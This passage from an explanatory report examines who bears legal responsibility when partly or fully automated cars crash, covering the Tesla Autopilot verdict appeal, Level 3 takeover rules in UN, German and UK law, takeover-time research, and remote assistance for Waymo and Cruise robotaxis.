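Tesla's supporters filed briefs there in July. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with three other business groups, argues that Florida law requires a car to be reasonably safe, not foolproof, and that manufacturers need not warn people about obvious dangers, such as speeding through a stop sign while searching for a phone. The plaintiffs' reply draws on McGee's testimony that he knew it was dangerous to look away but thought the car would protect him,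 a belief that a warning could have corrected.

Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The Chamber relies heavily on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), another Autopilot case, in which a Florida appeals court rejected a claim for punitive damages. The court reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art, complied with industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Federal judges applying Florida law normally follow such a decision unless they have reason to think the state's supreme court would disagree. *Banner* is probably Tesla's best argument against paying any punitive damages.

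The parties also disagree on a narrower point, how to calculate Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is generally three times compensatory damages. Judge Bloom tripled the full $129 million, which gives a cap of $387 million. The Chamber would triple only Tesla's $42.57 million share, which gives $127.71 million. It notes that under the judge's method, a company with 1% of the fault for a $1 million injury would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages.

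The Chamber cites *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds* (2023), in which Florida's supreme court compared $16 million in punitive damages with the defendant's half of a $300,000 award. But $16 million is 53 times even the full award, so the choice may have made little difference to that case. The Chamber also argues that the US Constitution may require a ratio of about one to one when compensation is already large. The possible rulings lead to very different payments:

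| Ruling, if the jury's compensation figure stands | Punitive damages ($ million) | Tesla's total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict upheld | 200.00 | 242.57 |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | 127.71 | 170.28 |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | 42.57 | 85.14 |
| No punitive damages | 0 | 42.57 |
| Judgment for Tesla | 0 | 0 |

Tesla has also asked for a new trial, arguing that evidence about Musk, other crashes and missing data prejudiced the jury. The argument about missing data is awkward for Tesla because, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Judge Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs didn't exist. Tesla had described its failure to produce evidence sooner as a mistake.

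The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla too. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make these systems failed in March 2026, though its sponsor can file it again. The Eleventh Circuit had not publicly ruled by early December.

### Earlier trials, settlements and the Gardena prosecution

Tesla won its first trials over Autopilot. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb. That October a jury in Riverside, California, cleared the company over the death of Micah Lee, whose Model 3 had left a highway and hit a tree. Lee had been drinking. The jury had to decide whether the car had a manufacturing defect, the kind of claim Judge Bloom dismissed in Benavides. The earlier verdicts therefore conflict less with the Miami one than they appear to.

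Since the Miami verdict, Tesla has continued to settle cases before they reach a jury. In 2023 Genesis Mendoza died when his Model S hit a fire engine at about 70 mph with Autopilot on. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that Tesla settled the case in September 2026 on confidential terms. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a fraudulent misrepresentation claim proceed. But claims about marketing have had mixed results. Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports that another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, undid a class action by customers who said Tesla had misled them about self-driving.

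Criminal law has treated the driver as responsible. On 29 December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on. It ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged Riad, but not Tesla, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

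A Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors had detected a hand on the wheel, but nobody had touched the brakes in the six minutes before the crash. Riad had apparently done the one thing the system's design required of him and still failed in his legal duty. The type of proceeding also matters a great deal, because Riad's prosecution concerned his own conduct, whereas the Miami jury could divide the fault and punish Tesla.

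### What the regulator found

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the U.S. car safety regulator, reached conclusions close to the plaintiffs'. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida quotes NHTSA's finding that Autopilot's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention and appropriate use". NHTSA said the controls on how drivers used the system were too weak for how much of the driving it did. In the crashes NHTSA examined, drivers commonly took evasive action late or not at all. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver isn't in control.

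Tesla responded in December 2023 with a recall of about two million cars, delivered as a software update. The update added warnings and suspensions but still didn't confine Autopilot to the roads Tesla had designed it for. NHTSA then noted 20 crashes in updated cars and opened a second investigation into whether the recall was adequate.

NHTSA has since investigated Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable system, which handles junctions and city streets but still requires a supervising driver. One investigation concerns how the system performs in poor visibility. According to Electrek, NHTSA had upgraded that investigation by July 2026 to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million vehicles, the stage from which it can seek a recall. Another investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights.

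A more capable system can make the supervisor's job harder by encouraging the same automation complacency as in the Uber case. In Koopman's example, a driver whose car has stopped correctly at 999 stop signs in a row is unlikely to be ready to brake when it misses the next one. A Level 2 system that rarely fails therefore needs better driver monitoring.

### How ordinary people divide the blame

Psychologists had studied how people assign blame for such crashes before the Miami jury reached its verdict. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked participants about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A primary driver and a secondary driver who could intervene shared control of the car, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more,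 whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

The researchers worried that if jurors discount a machine's mistake whenever a human also made one, lawsuits may put too little pressure on manufacturers. They suggested that national safety rules might be needed instead.

*Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid* (Beckers et al., 2022) reports a later experiment in which participants mainly blamed the driver even when they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, but McGee is a poor example of it because he had 11 seconds to see the junction.

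The 67–33 division of fault fits these experiments fairly well. The jury found fault with both McGee and the car's design, and blamed the human about twice as much. The punitive damages don't fit the prediction that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers. The jurors had heard about 23 strikeouts, Musk's promises and the missing data, whereas the experiments used short descriptions of invented crashes. The jurors could also decide separately who caused the deaths and injuries and whether Tesla deserved punishment, so they could blame the driver more and still make the company pay more.

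## Laws for cars that drive themselves until they ask for help

Tesla told its drivers to watch the road at all times, but a Level 3 car lets its user look away until it makes a takeover request. The user is a backup human, in law as well as in design, until the request and a required human after it. The law then requires the user to respond, and a car approved under the main international rules stops if they don't.

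### A takeover under UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers "automated lane keeping systems". It took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* lists 57 parties. The systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original text covered speeds up to 60 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*), which in practice meant traffic jams. The limit is now 130 km/h.

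If the car can predict that it will need the user, for example at its motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. For unexpected problems, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must ask as soon as it detects them. The table shows what happens if the user does nothing, assuming that the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the hardest braking the regulation normally intends for this stop.

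| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered from 60 km/h | Distance covered from 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and keeps driving; any film on a built-in screen stops | 0 m | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger, and it must now include vibration | 67 m | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins the "minimum risk manoeuvre": hazard lights on, braking to a stop | 167 m | 361 m |
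| About 14 seconds (from 60 km/h) or 19 seconds (from 130 km/h) | Comes to a standstill | 201 m | 524 m |

The car has to stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances. A system that can change lanes may stop on the hard shoulder, but a simpler one stops in its own lane. The system then switches itself off, and the user has to restart the engine before reactivating it. This requirement is not much stricter than the penalty George McGee avoided in his Tesla by shifting into park and back into drive.

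The driver does not always get the ten seconds. If the car or its driving system has a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre at once. An obstacle can also be too close. At 130 km/h the sensors must detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in just over four seconds. A takeover request is little use against a stationary lorry that comes into view at that distance, so the car has to brake by itself, with full force if necessary. Uber's test car, by contrast, left the hardest braking to its operator.

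The regulation also requires the car to check that it still has a backup. It must ask the user to take over if they leave the seat for more than a second or undo their seat belt. To count as available, the user must also have satisfied at least two tests, such as blinking or moving their head consciously, within the last 30 seconds. If they haven't, the car warns them, then asks them to take over after at most 15 seconds. Someone who falls asleep could therefore travel for about 55 seconds before the car begins to stop, or roughly 2 km at 130 km/h. The car drives itself throughout, so this is much less dangerous than it would be in a Tesla on Autopilot.

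### Looking away in Germany

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017, before any such car was on sale there. Under section 1b, reproduced in the legal publisher Haufe's *§§ 1*, drivers may turn away from the traffic and the controls while the system drives. They must stay alert enough to resume control without delay when the system prompts them, or when they notice, or obviously should notice, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. For example, a driver who feels a tyre burst probably has to take over without waiting for a prompt.

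The person who switched the system on is still legally the driver, even though the car does the driving. According to the German federal government's evaluation of its automated driving law, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), drivers who meet the law's conditions can look away without risking an accusation of negligence. Drivers of Level 2 cars don't have this protection.

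People disagreed from the start about how far the driver may turn away from driving. The law firm Noerr read the draft bill as prohibiting sleep, newspapers and films, because any of them could dull the driver's perception. But *Autonomous Driving*, a report on BMW by the German technology site heise online, describes watching a film or reading a book as permitted in a Level 3 car. The UN regulation also requires the car to switch off entertainment on its built-in screens when it needs the driver, which implies that drivers will use them. Drivers still may not sleep, because they must stay alert.

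The law also doesn't set a number of seconds for the takeover. Germany's federation of consumer organisations, vzbv, complained in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that the draft didn't define a timely takeover request. The final text requires the car to give "sufficient" time and the driver to respond without culpable delay, which the government says depends on the individual case. Drivers have to rely on the UN regulation for a number, but its ten seconds only determine when the car may start to stop and don't give the driver a right to wait that long.

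### Who pays after a German crash

Germany kept its existing liability rules, which the reinsurer Gen Re summarises. They share the cost of a crash between three parties:

- The *keeper*, usually the owner, is strictly liable for harm caused by operating the car. In practice their compulsory insurer pays.
- The *driver* is liable for fault, and the law presumes fault unless the driver disproves it. Someone who was lawfully looking away, and got no request, has a good defence.
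- The *manufacturer* is liable under the general law on defective products and negligence. An insurer that has paid a victim can try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

In 2017 parliament doubled the cap on the keeper's strict liability for crashes caused by the automated system, to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property. The higher cap makes sense because a victim who can't blame the driver depends more on the keeper's insurance. The upper house had also recommended making manufacturers strictly liable under the same act, but the lower house declined.

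The victim is therefore fairly sure of compensation, and the dispute is between the insurer and the manufacturer. The insurer still has to show a defect, which is difficult with driving software. The new EU product liability directive should help somewhat, because it explicitly covers software and makes evidence easier to obtain, but it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

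### Britain's user-in-charge

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than German law by removing the driver's usual criminal responsibility while the car drives itself. To qualify, a car must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings so they can intervene immediately. A Level 2 car doesn't qualify, however well it drives, because it needs a driver to monitor it in this way.

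Each authorised car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, normally its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for making sure the car keeps meeting the test. If the car breaks traffic law, regulators can fine the entity, require it to fix the problem or withdraw the authorisation. Hiding safety information from the regulator or lying about it can be a crime.

The person in the driving seat is the *user-in-charge*. They can't be prosecuted if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, or for anything else about the way it drives itself. They must still be fit and qualified to drive, and they remain responsible for things like insurance and seat belts.

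When the car issues a "transition demand", it must keep driving safely for a set transition period. The user keeps their immunity until that period ends, unless they take control sooner and become an ordinary driver again. Even after the immunity ends, the car must be designed to deal safely with a user's failure to respond. The British approach is clearer than the German one because the user's duty to take over depends on a signal, whereas a German driver may have to work out that something is wrong without one.

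The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 covers civil claims. If an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim without anyone having to prove fault. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The user-in-charge can also be compensated as a victim, unless the crash was entirely due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when it shouldn't have.

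Only part of this is in force. The insurer's duty took effect in April 2021, but it applied only to cars on an official list, which was empty when Parliament passed the 2024 Act. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* says the cars that could qualify are those approved under Regulation 157. Most of the 2024 Act needs further regulations before it applies, so British drivers can't rely on the new immunity until the full scheme starts, which the government plans for the second half of 2027.

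### How long it takes to get back to the wheel

Researchers have tested whether ten seconds is long enough, mostly in simulators. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people watch the road or read a magazine while a simulated car drove itself at 70 mph, then take over when it asked. Nothing dangerous was happening and they could take their time. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds after watching the road and 6.1 seconds after reading. The slowest person took nearly 26 seconds after watching the road and 21 after reading.

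The Bundesregierung reviewed several German studies that looked at how much warning people need:

- Damböck and colleagues (2012) varied the time between the request and the point where the system could no longer cope. With eight seconds, participants drove about as well on average as people who had been driving manually all along, but some still made mistakes.
- Petermann-Stock and colleagues (2013) let participants take over in a simulated traffic jam when the car ahead braked. They concluded that the system should keep driving for five to ten seconds after a request, and recommended eight to ten for a comfortable planned handover.
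- Feldhütter and colleagues (2019) gave tired drivers only five or six seconds before they reached an obstacle. With less time, drivers reacted sooner but drove worse, often braking too hard.

By these measures, ten seconds is reasonable for a typical driver but too short for the slowest people in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, who would have found the car stopped or nearly stopped. However, they had no alarm that grew stronger after four seconds, and would probably have hurried if they had.

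How well drivers take over depends on tiredness as well as time. In a test-track study cited by the government, participants' fatigue peaked after about 20 minutes on average if they had nothing else to do. In a simulator study, nearly half of participants became tired after about half an hour, and about a quarter showed severe fatigue or briefly fell asleep. The tired drivers handled the takeover worse and crashed more. An interesting activity limited the rise in fatigue in the test-track study and prevented it in another simulator study.

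Noerr's strict reading of the draft could therefore have made German roads less safe. After half an hour, a driver who has to watch the motorway with nothing else to do may be a worse backup than one who is reading, even if the reader takes a second or two longer to reach the wheel. The experiments don't establish which effect is larger on a real commute, but they undermine the assumption that restricting drivers more always makes them readier to take over.

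### Understanding the road

A driver can have their hands on the wheel without knowing what is around them. To measure this awareness separately, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road and judge their relative speeds. Participants placed the cars more accurately as the clips lengthened, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgment of speed was still improving at 20 seconds.

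A real driver might need longer than the participants, who were looking at a screen and didn't have to put anything down or steer. But drivers can stay in their lane without knowing where all the other traffic is, so the result matters most when they have to change lanes straight away, for instance because of roadworks.

Klamroth and colleagues (2020), whose study the government also reviewed, used a "Wizard of Oz" car, which a hidden person drives while participants believe it is automated. On motorways and a test track, participants didn't adequately check their mirrors or look over their shoulders before and during the takeover. In denser traffic they took over faster but tended to steer less evenly. In a simulator study by Walch and colleagues (2015), some participants intervened without first looking at the traffic, even though the warning was designed to prevent this.

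Regulation 157 only partly deals with this problem. If a user responds to a request by taking hold of the wheel, the car must confirm that they are attentive before it switches the system off. A user who is looking mainly at the road ahead counts as attentive, and the car doesn't have to check whether they know about the motorcycle behind them. The user can also end the automated driving by holding the wheel and overriding the steering or the brakes. Emergency braking and stability control stay on.

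A fast, confused response to the car's request for help may be more dangerous than no response. If the user does nothing, the car makes a controlled stop. Grabbing the wheel after two seconds gives up that protection, and the user may swerve into a lane they haven't checked. Regulators could reduce the risk by requiring the car to keep helping for a while after the driver takes over. Klamroth and colleagues recommended this kind of assistance, particularly for traffic behind the car.

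### Level 3 cars on sale in late 2026

Very few people have owned a Level 3 car, and in late 2026 it is hard to buy a new one. Mercedes introduced Drive Pilot in 2021, and BMW introduced Personal Pilot L3 in 2024. According to heise online, these were the only Level 3 systems offered in Germany, with Drive Pilot working at up to 95 km/h and Personal Pilot L3 at up to 60 km/h.

Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot from the S-Class it relaunched in January 2026, and EVMagz reported that the updated EQS was expected to lose it later in the year. Dnistran points out in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that this ended the only eyes-off system for private cars in the United States. BMW removed its system when it updated the 7 Series in the spring. Carscoops adds that Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Jeep, was also pulling back.

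Mercedes and BMW abandoned Level 3 mainly because customers paid a lot for something they could rarely use. BMW charged €5,110 in Germany for a system that didn't work in construction zones, in rain or below 3°C, according to BMWBlog. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, 2026) reports that both companies saw too few uses for an expensive technology. *BMW's L3 Retreat* (TechInsights, 2026) argues that BMW had also managed, but not solved, the problem of handing control back to the driver. The system's low speed limit supports this view, since a car can stop in its lane at much less risk at 60 km/h than at 130.

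Mercedes is replacing Drive Pilot with MB.Drive Assist Pro, which drives from one address to another but needs constant supervision. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that early access in some Californian cities was to begin in December. An owner who was only a backup in an older S-Class, and could legally look away, is required by rule to watch the road in the new one, although it can drive itself in many more places.

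Manufacturers are still developing Level 3 systems. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is working on a version for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), which would make it useful on an open motorway. General Motors plans an eyes-off system for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026).

In December 2025, China's industry ministry approved two Level 3 models, but for trials by designated operators rather than for sale to the public. Lambert (2026) reports in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* that Volkswagen has since obtained a test permit in the city of Hefei and is aiming for deliveries in 2027. China's new mandatory standard applies to new models from July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, notes that the standard will require a Level 3 car to be able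 to change lanes as part of its stop if the user fails to take over. This is stricter than Regulation 157, which lets a car that can't change lanes stop in its current lane.

### What manufacturers promise about liability

Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability when its cars were in autonomous mode. Mercedes made the best-known such promise about a car people could buy. When it brought Drive Pilot to the United States, it said it would take responsibility if the system caused a crash while a customer was using it properly.

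Philip Koopman, the safety engineer whose questions about driver monitoring came up in the Tesla case, objected that this promised much less than it seemed to. As he read it, Mercedes was accepting product liability, which it already had. A victim would still have to prove the car was defective, which can require expensive experts and access to the software. If a human driver runs a red light, the victim only has to show the driver was careless.

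His criticism is fair, but the promise had some value, because a manufacturer that has publicly accepted responsibility will find it harder to blame a customer who was looking away as instructed. The promise leaves unclear what happens in harder cases, such as when a driver takes over late or badly. Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed treating the car's computer as a driver with its own duty of care, for which the manufacturer would answer. The human could not be found negligent until at least ten seconds after a takeover request.

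### Are the levels a safety standard?

Koopman's broader complaint is that J3016, which defines the driving levels, describes how a car and its user divide the work but isn't a safety standard. A car can meet the definition of Level 3 without being safe. The definition sets no minimum for how well the car must sense its surroundings or brake, and it doesn't require the car to stop if its user ignores a takeover request. A law that simply allows "Level 3 cars" therefore allows unsafe ones too.

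The carmakers' engineers would mostly agree, since SAE International calls the levels technical, not legal. Regulators can reply that they don't approve cars based on their level. Regulation 157 requires a car to avoid any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and independent testers must check its performance on tracks and public roads. Germany's government also found the SAE scheme too complicated for users and backed a simpler one with three roles for the driver: assistance, automation and autonomy.

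A UN forum moved further from the levels in June 2026, when it adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in general. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), these systems must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must have their safety management audited and keep monitoring their cars after sale. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, explains that the rules divide features by whether they need a "fallback user". If a feature needs one, the car must check that the user is ready before it hands over control, and must make a controlled stop if the user doesn't respond.

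The division can still confuse people about how safe the stop has to be. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (April 2026) proposed correcting a passage that implied different standards for the two kinds of feature. Under the proposed wording, both must aim to stop somewhere safe and legal once they leave the conditions they were designed for. This is sensible, because an unresponsive user gives no more help than an absent one.

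As written, the new rules address much of Koopman's criticism, but their effect depends on how strictly authorities test the manufacturers' evidence. The levels are still a useful short description of what the human has to do.

### A crash no court has decided

No court appears to have published a judgment about a crash in which a Level 3 system was driving. Few Level 3 cars exist, they have mostly driven slowly in traffic jams, and insurers usually settle ordinary damage claims.

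Suppose a car asks its user to take over at 130 km/h, gets no response and stops in the middle lane, where a lorry hits it. In Germany the keeper's insurer would probably pay at least part of the claim, depending on the lorry driver's share of the blame. The user would struggle to rebut the presumption of fault after ignoring the request. The manufacturer might also have to explain why the car didn't reach the hard shoulder.

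Once the British scheme is in force, the same user would lose their immunity at the end of the transition period. The insurer's duty to pay first applies to crashes a car causes while driving itself. Under Regulation 157 the system switches itself off after the stop, so an insurer might argue that the car was no longer driving itself when the lorry arrived. The better answer is probably that the car caused the crash by stopping there while it was still in control.

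A court deciding who was at fault would rely heavily on the car's data. Regulation 157 requires a recorder that logs each takeover request, the reason for it, the start of any minimum risk manoeuvre and the way the driver took back control. The recorder has to keep these events in order, but its timestamps need to be accurate only to within a second. That is accurate enough to show that a user did nothing for ten seconds, but if the user grabbed the wheel a second before the impact, it may not be enough to show whether the human or the car made the fatal mistake.

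## Driverless taxis with remote staff

A Level 3 car hands difficult situations to the person in the driving seat. A Level 4 driverless taxi has nobody there, so in an ambiguous situation it can send a question to a remote worker, who may be in another country. The industry calls this remote assistance. Companies describe the remote worker as a backup, which is accurate for most of a trip, but when the car stops and waits for an answer, the worker is required for that step.

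### How a Waymo asks for help

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, explained its system in a letter from its head of operations to Senator Edward Markey (McNamara, 2026). A car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation where more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed alone. Nobody watches the car continuously. The request goes to an available human agent with the right training, who usually deals with it in seconds and then returns to a general pool.

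According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. In most exchanges, the agent answers a question from the car, such as which lane an odd arrangement of traffic cones closes. In harder cases, the agent can request a particular lane or propose a path for the car to follow.

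The car's software makes the final driving decision and can reject or delay a suggestion from remote staff. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited to follow a proposed path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car also does all the emergency braking and swerving itself, so preventing collisions isn't the remote staff's job.

While it waits, the car keeps reassessing the scene, and McNamara writes that it resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. If it can't resolve a request, it may stay where it is. If it loses its connection to the agents, it is designed to find a safe place to pull over. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has a similar rule. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

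### Advice and remote driving

A remote driver, by contrast, operates the steering and brakes over a data link, so even a short delay can cause a crash. Waymo says it has never used remote driving on the road. It has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Tesla's remote staff can drive its robotaxis at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

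In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman argues that the line between advising and driving is less clear than Waymo suggests, because a person can count as a driver by supplying a single input, even without an accelerator. On this view, a Waymo might drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it requests help from a remote agent. That probably overstates the agent's role, because a Level 2 driver has to watch the road and brake in an emergency. But the agent's answer can still determine whether the car breaks the law.

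On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it illegally. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's findings are preliminary.

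Markey's office cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice, and the doubt is justified. The software is a good check on advice about physical obstacles. For example, a car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. But the car in this incident requested help with the bus because its software could not reliably identify what the sensors detected, so it had little basis for recognising a wrong answer. The software is therefore a poor check on the judgments for which it most needs a person.

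### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. A more senior team, based entirely in the United States, handled collisions and dealt with the police.

Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote staff on 3 February. The same month, a Waymo executive told a Senate hearing about the agents in the Philippines. Markey's office found that Waymo was the only one of the seven with agents overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of agents had no US driving licence. Waymo requires a local licence and trains its overseas agents on American road rules. Rep. Buddy Carter, a Republican, was also worried about foreign staff and asked the transportation secretary to investigate (Office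 of Rep. Buddy Carter, 2026).

Distance adds a small delay. Waymo's median one-way transmission time is 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 30 mph travels about 4 feet in the extra tenth of a second. If the agent takes five seconds to look at the scene and answer, the car could travel 220 feet. The agent's response time therefore matters much more than their location, and the agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan.

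All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help, which would be more useful to know than the number of remote agents. Waymo called it a trade secret. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether 70 agents are plenty or barely enough, or how much of a car's safety record depends on them.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send requests for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the spike in requests created a backlog and some cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

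If 1,000 cars request help at once and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, 70 agents need about seven minutes to clear the backlog. By then, many of the cars may have reached another dark junction.

Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times during a December power outage in San Francisco, according to city officials cited in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Waymo's crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and first responders had to move two more.

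The cars that waited were designed to treat the remote agent as a required human. Waiting makes sense when one car is uncertain at a junction, but not when hundreds of cars do it at once in front of fire engines. Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes the agent more of a backup, but also removes a check that Waymo had added out of caution.

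### The Cruise crash

A crash two years earlier had shown the danger of a car that doesn't wait. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian crossed against the signal at Fifth and Market Streets and stopped in the road because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled.

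Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used investigators' reports to reconstruct what followed. Times are in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph, in view of the Cruise car's camera |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane; immediate braking would avoid her, but the car speeds up slightly |
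| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and wrongly records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to its video and audio |
| 5.8 | It detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

The pullover was a safety feature. After a minor collision, a car is usually safer at the kerb than in a traffic lane, so the software was moving the car there to reach a minimal risk condition. The car might have gone up to 100 feet if her body hadn't made the wheel slip. She survived with severe injuries.

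Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from remote staff before it moved again, because it had recently lost track of a pedestrian. Instead, it waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. A required human would have been very valuable here, because keeping a car stopped after it has hit someone has little downside. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also mentions the precaution of keeping a safety driver in the car while the technology was still developing.

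A Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, who had minor injuries, and stopped in its lane almost immediately. The NTSB reports that a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. But Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision with or without an agent's confirmation, so this case doesn't establish that they always wait for an agent before pulling over.

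### What Cruise's remote staff knew

Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The report includes notes from an earlier internal interview in which one remote worker described seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and hearing bumps. Another saw that the car "was already pulling over".

The evidence does not fully support Koopman's conclusion that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost at once. Someone could see the impact and the later movement without realising that the woman was still under the car. Quinn Emanuel couldn't ask the two workers what they had understood, because it learned of them only after Cruise had laid off much of its staff, and one then declined an interview and the other didn't respond.

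Even if the remote staff understood immediately, they had only about four seconds before the car stopped without waiting for their answer. Their knowledge mattered more for what Cruise told others afterwards. An engineer worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had probably dragged the pedestrian, and told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees knew before Cruise met its regulators later that day.

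### Penalties for the company

In those meetings, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a video of the dragging without mentioning it aloud, and connection problems interrupted the video in several meetings. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator. It kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, after its leaders knew otherwise.

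California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024) reports that NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reporting. The state's utilities commission, which licenses paid rides, imposed a $112,500 penalty. The Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe* reports that the pedestrian reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with General Motors.

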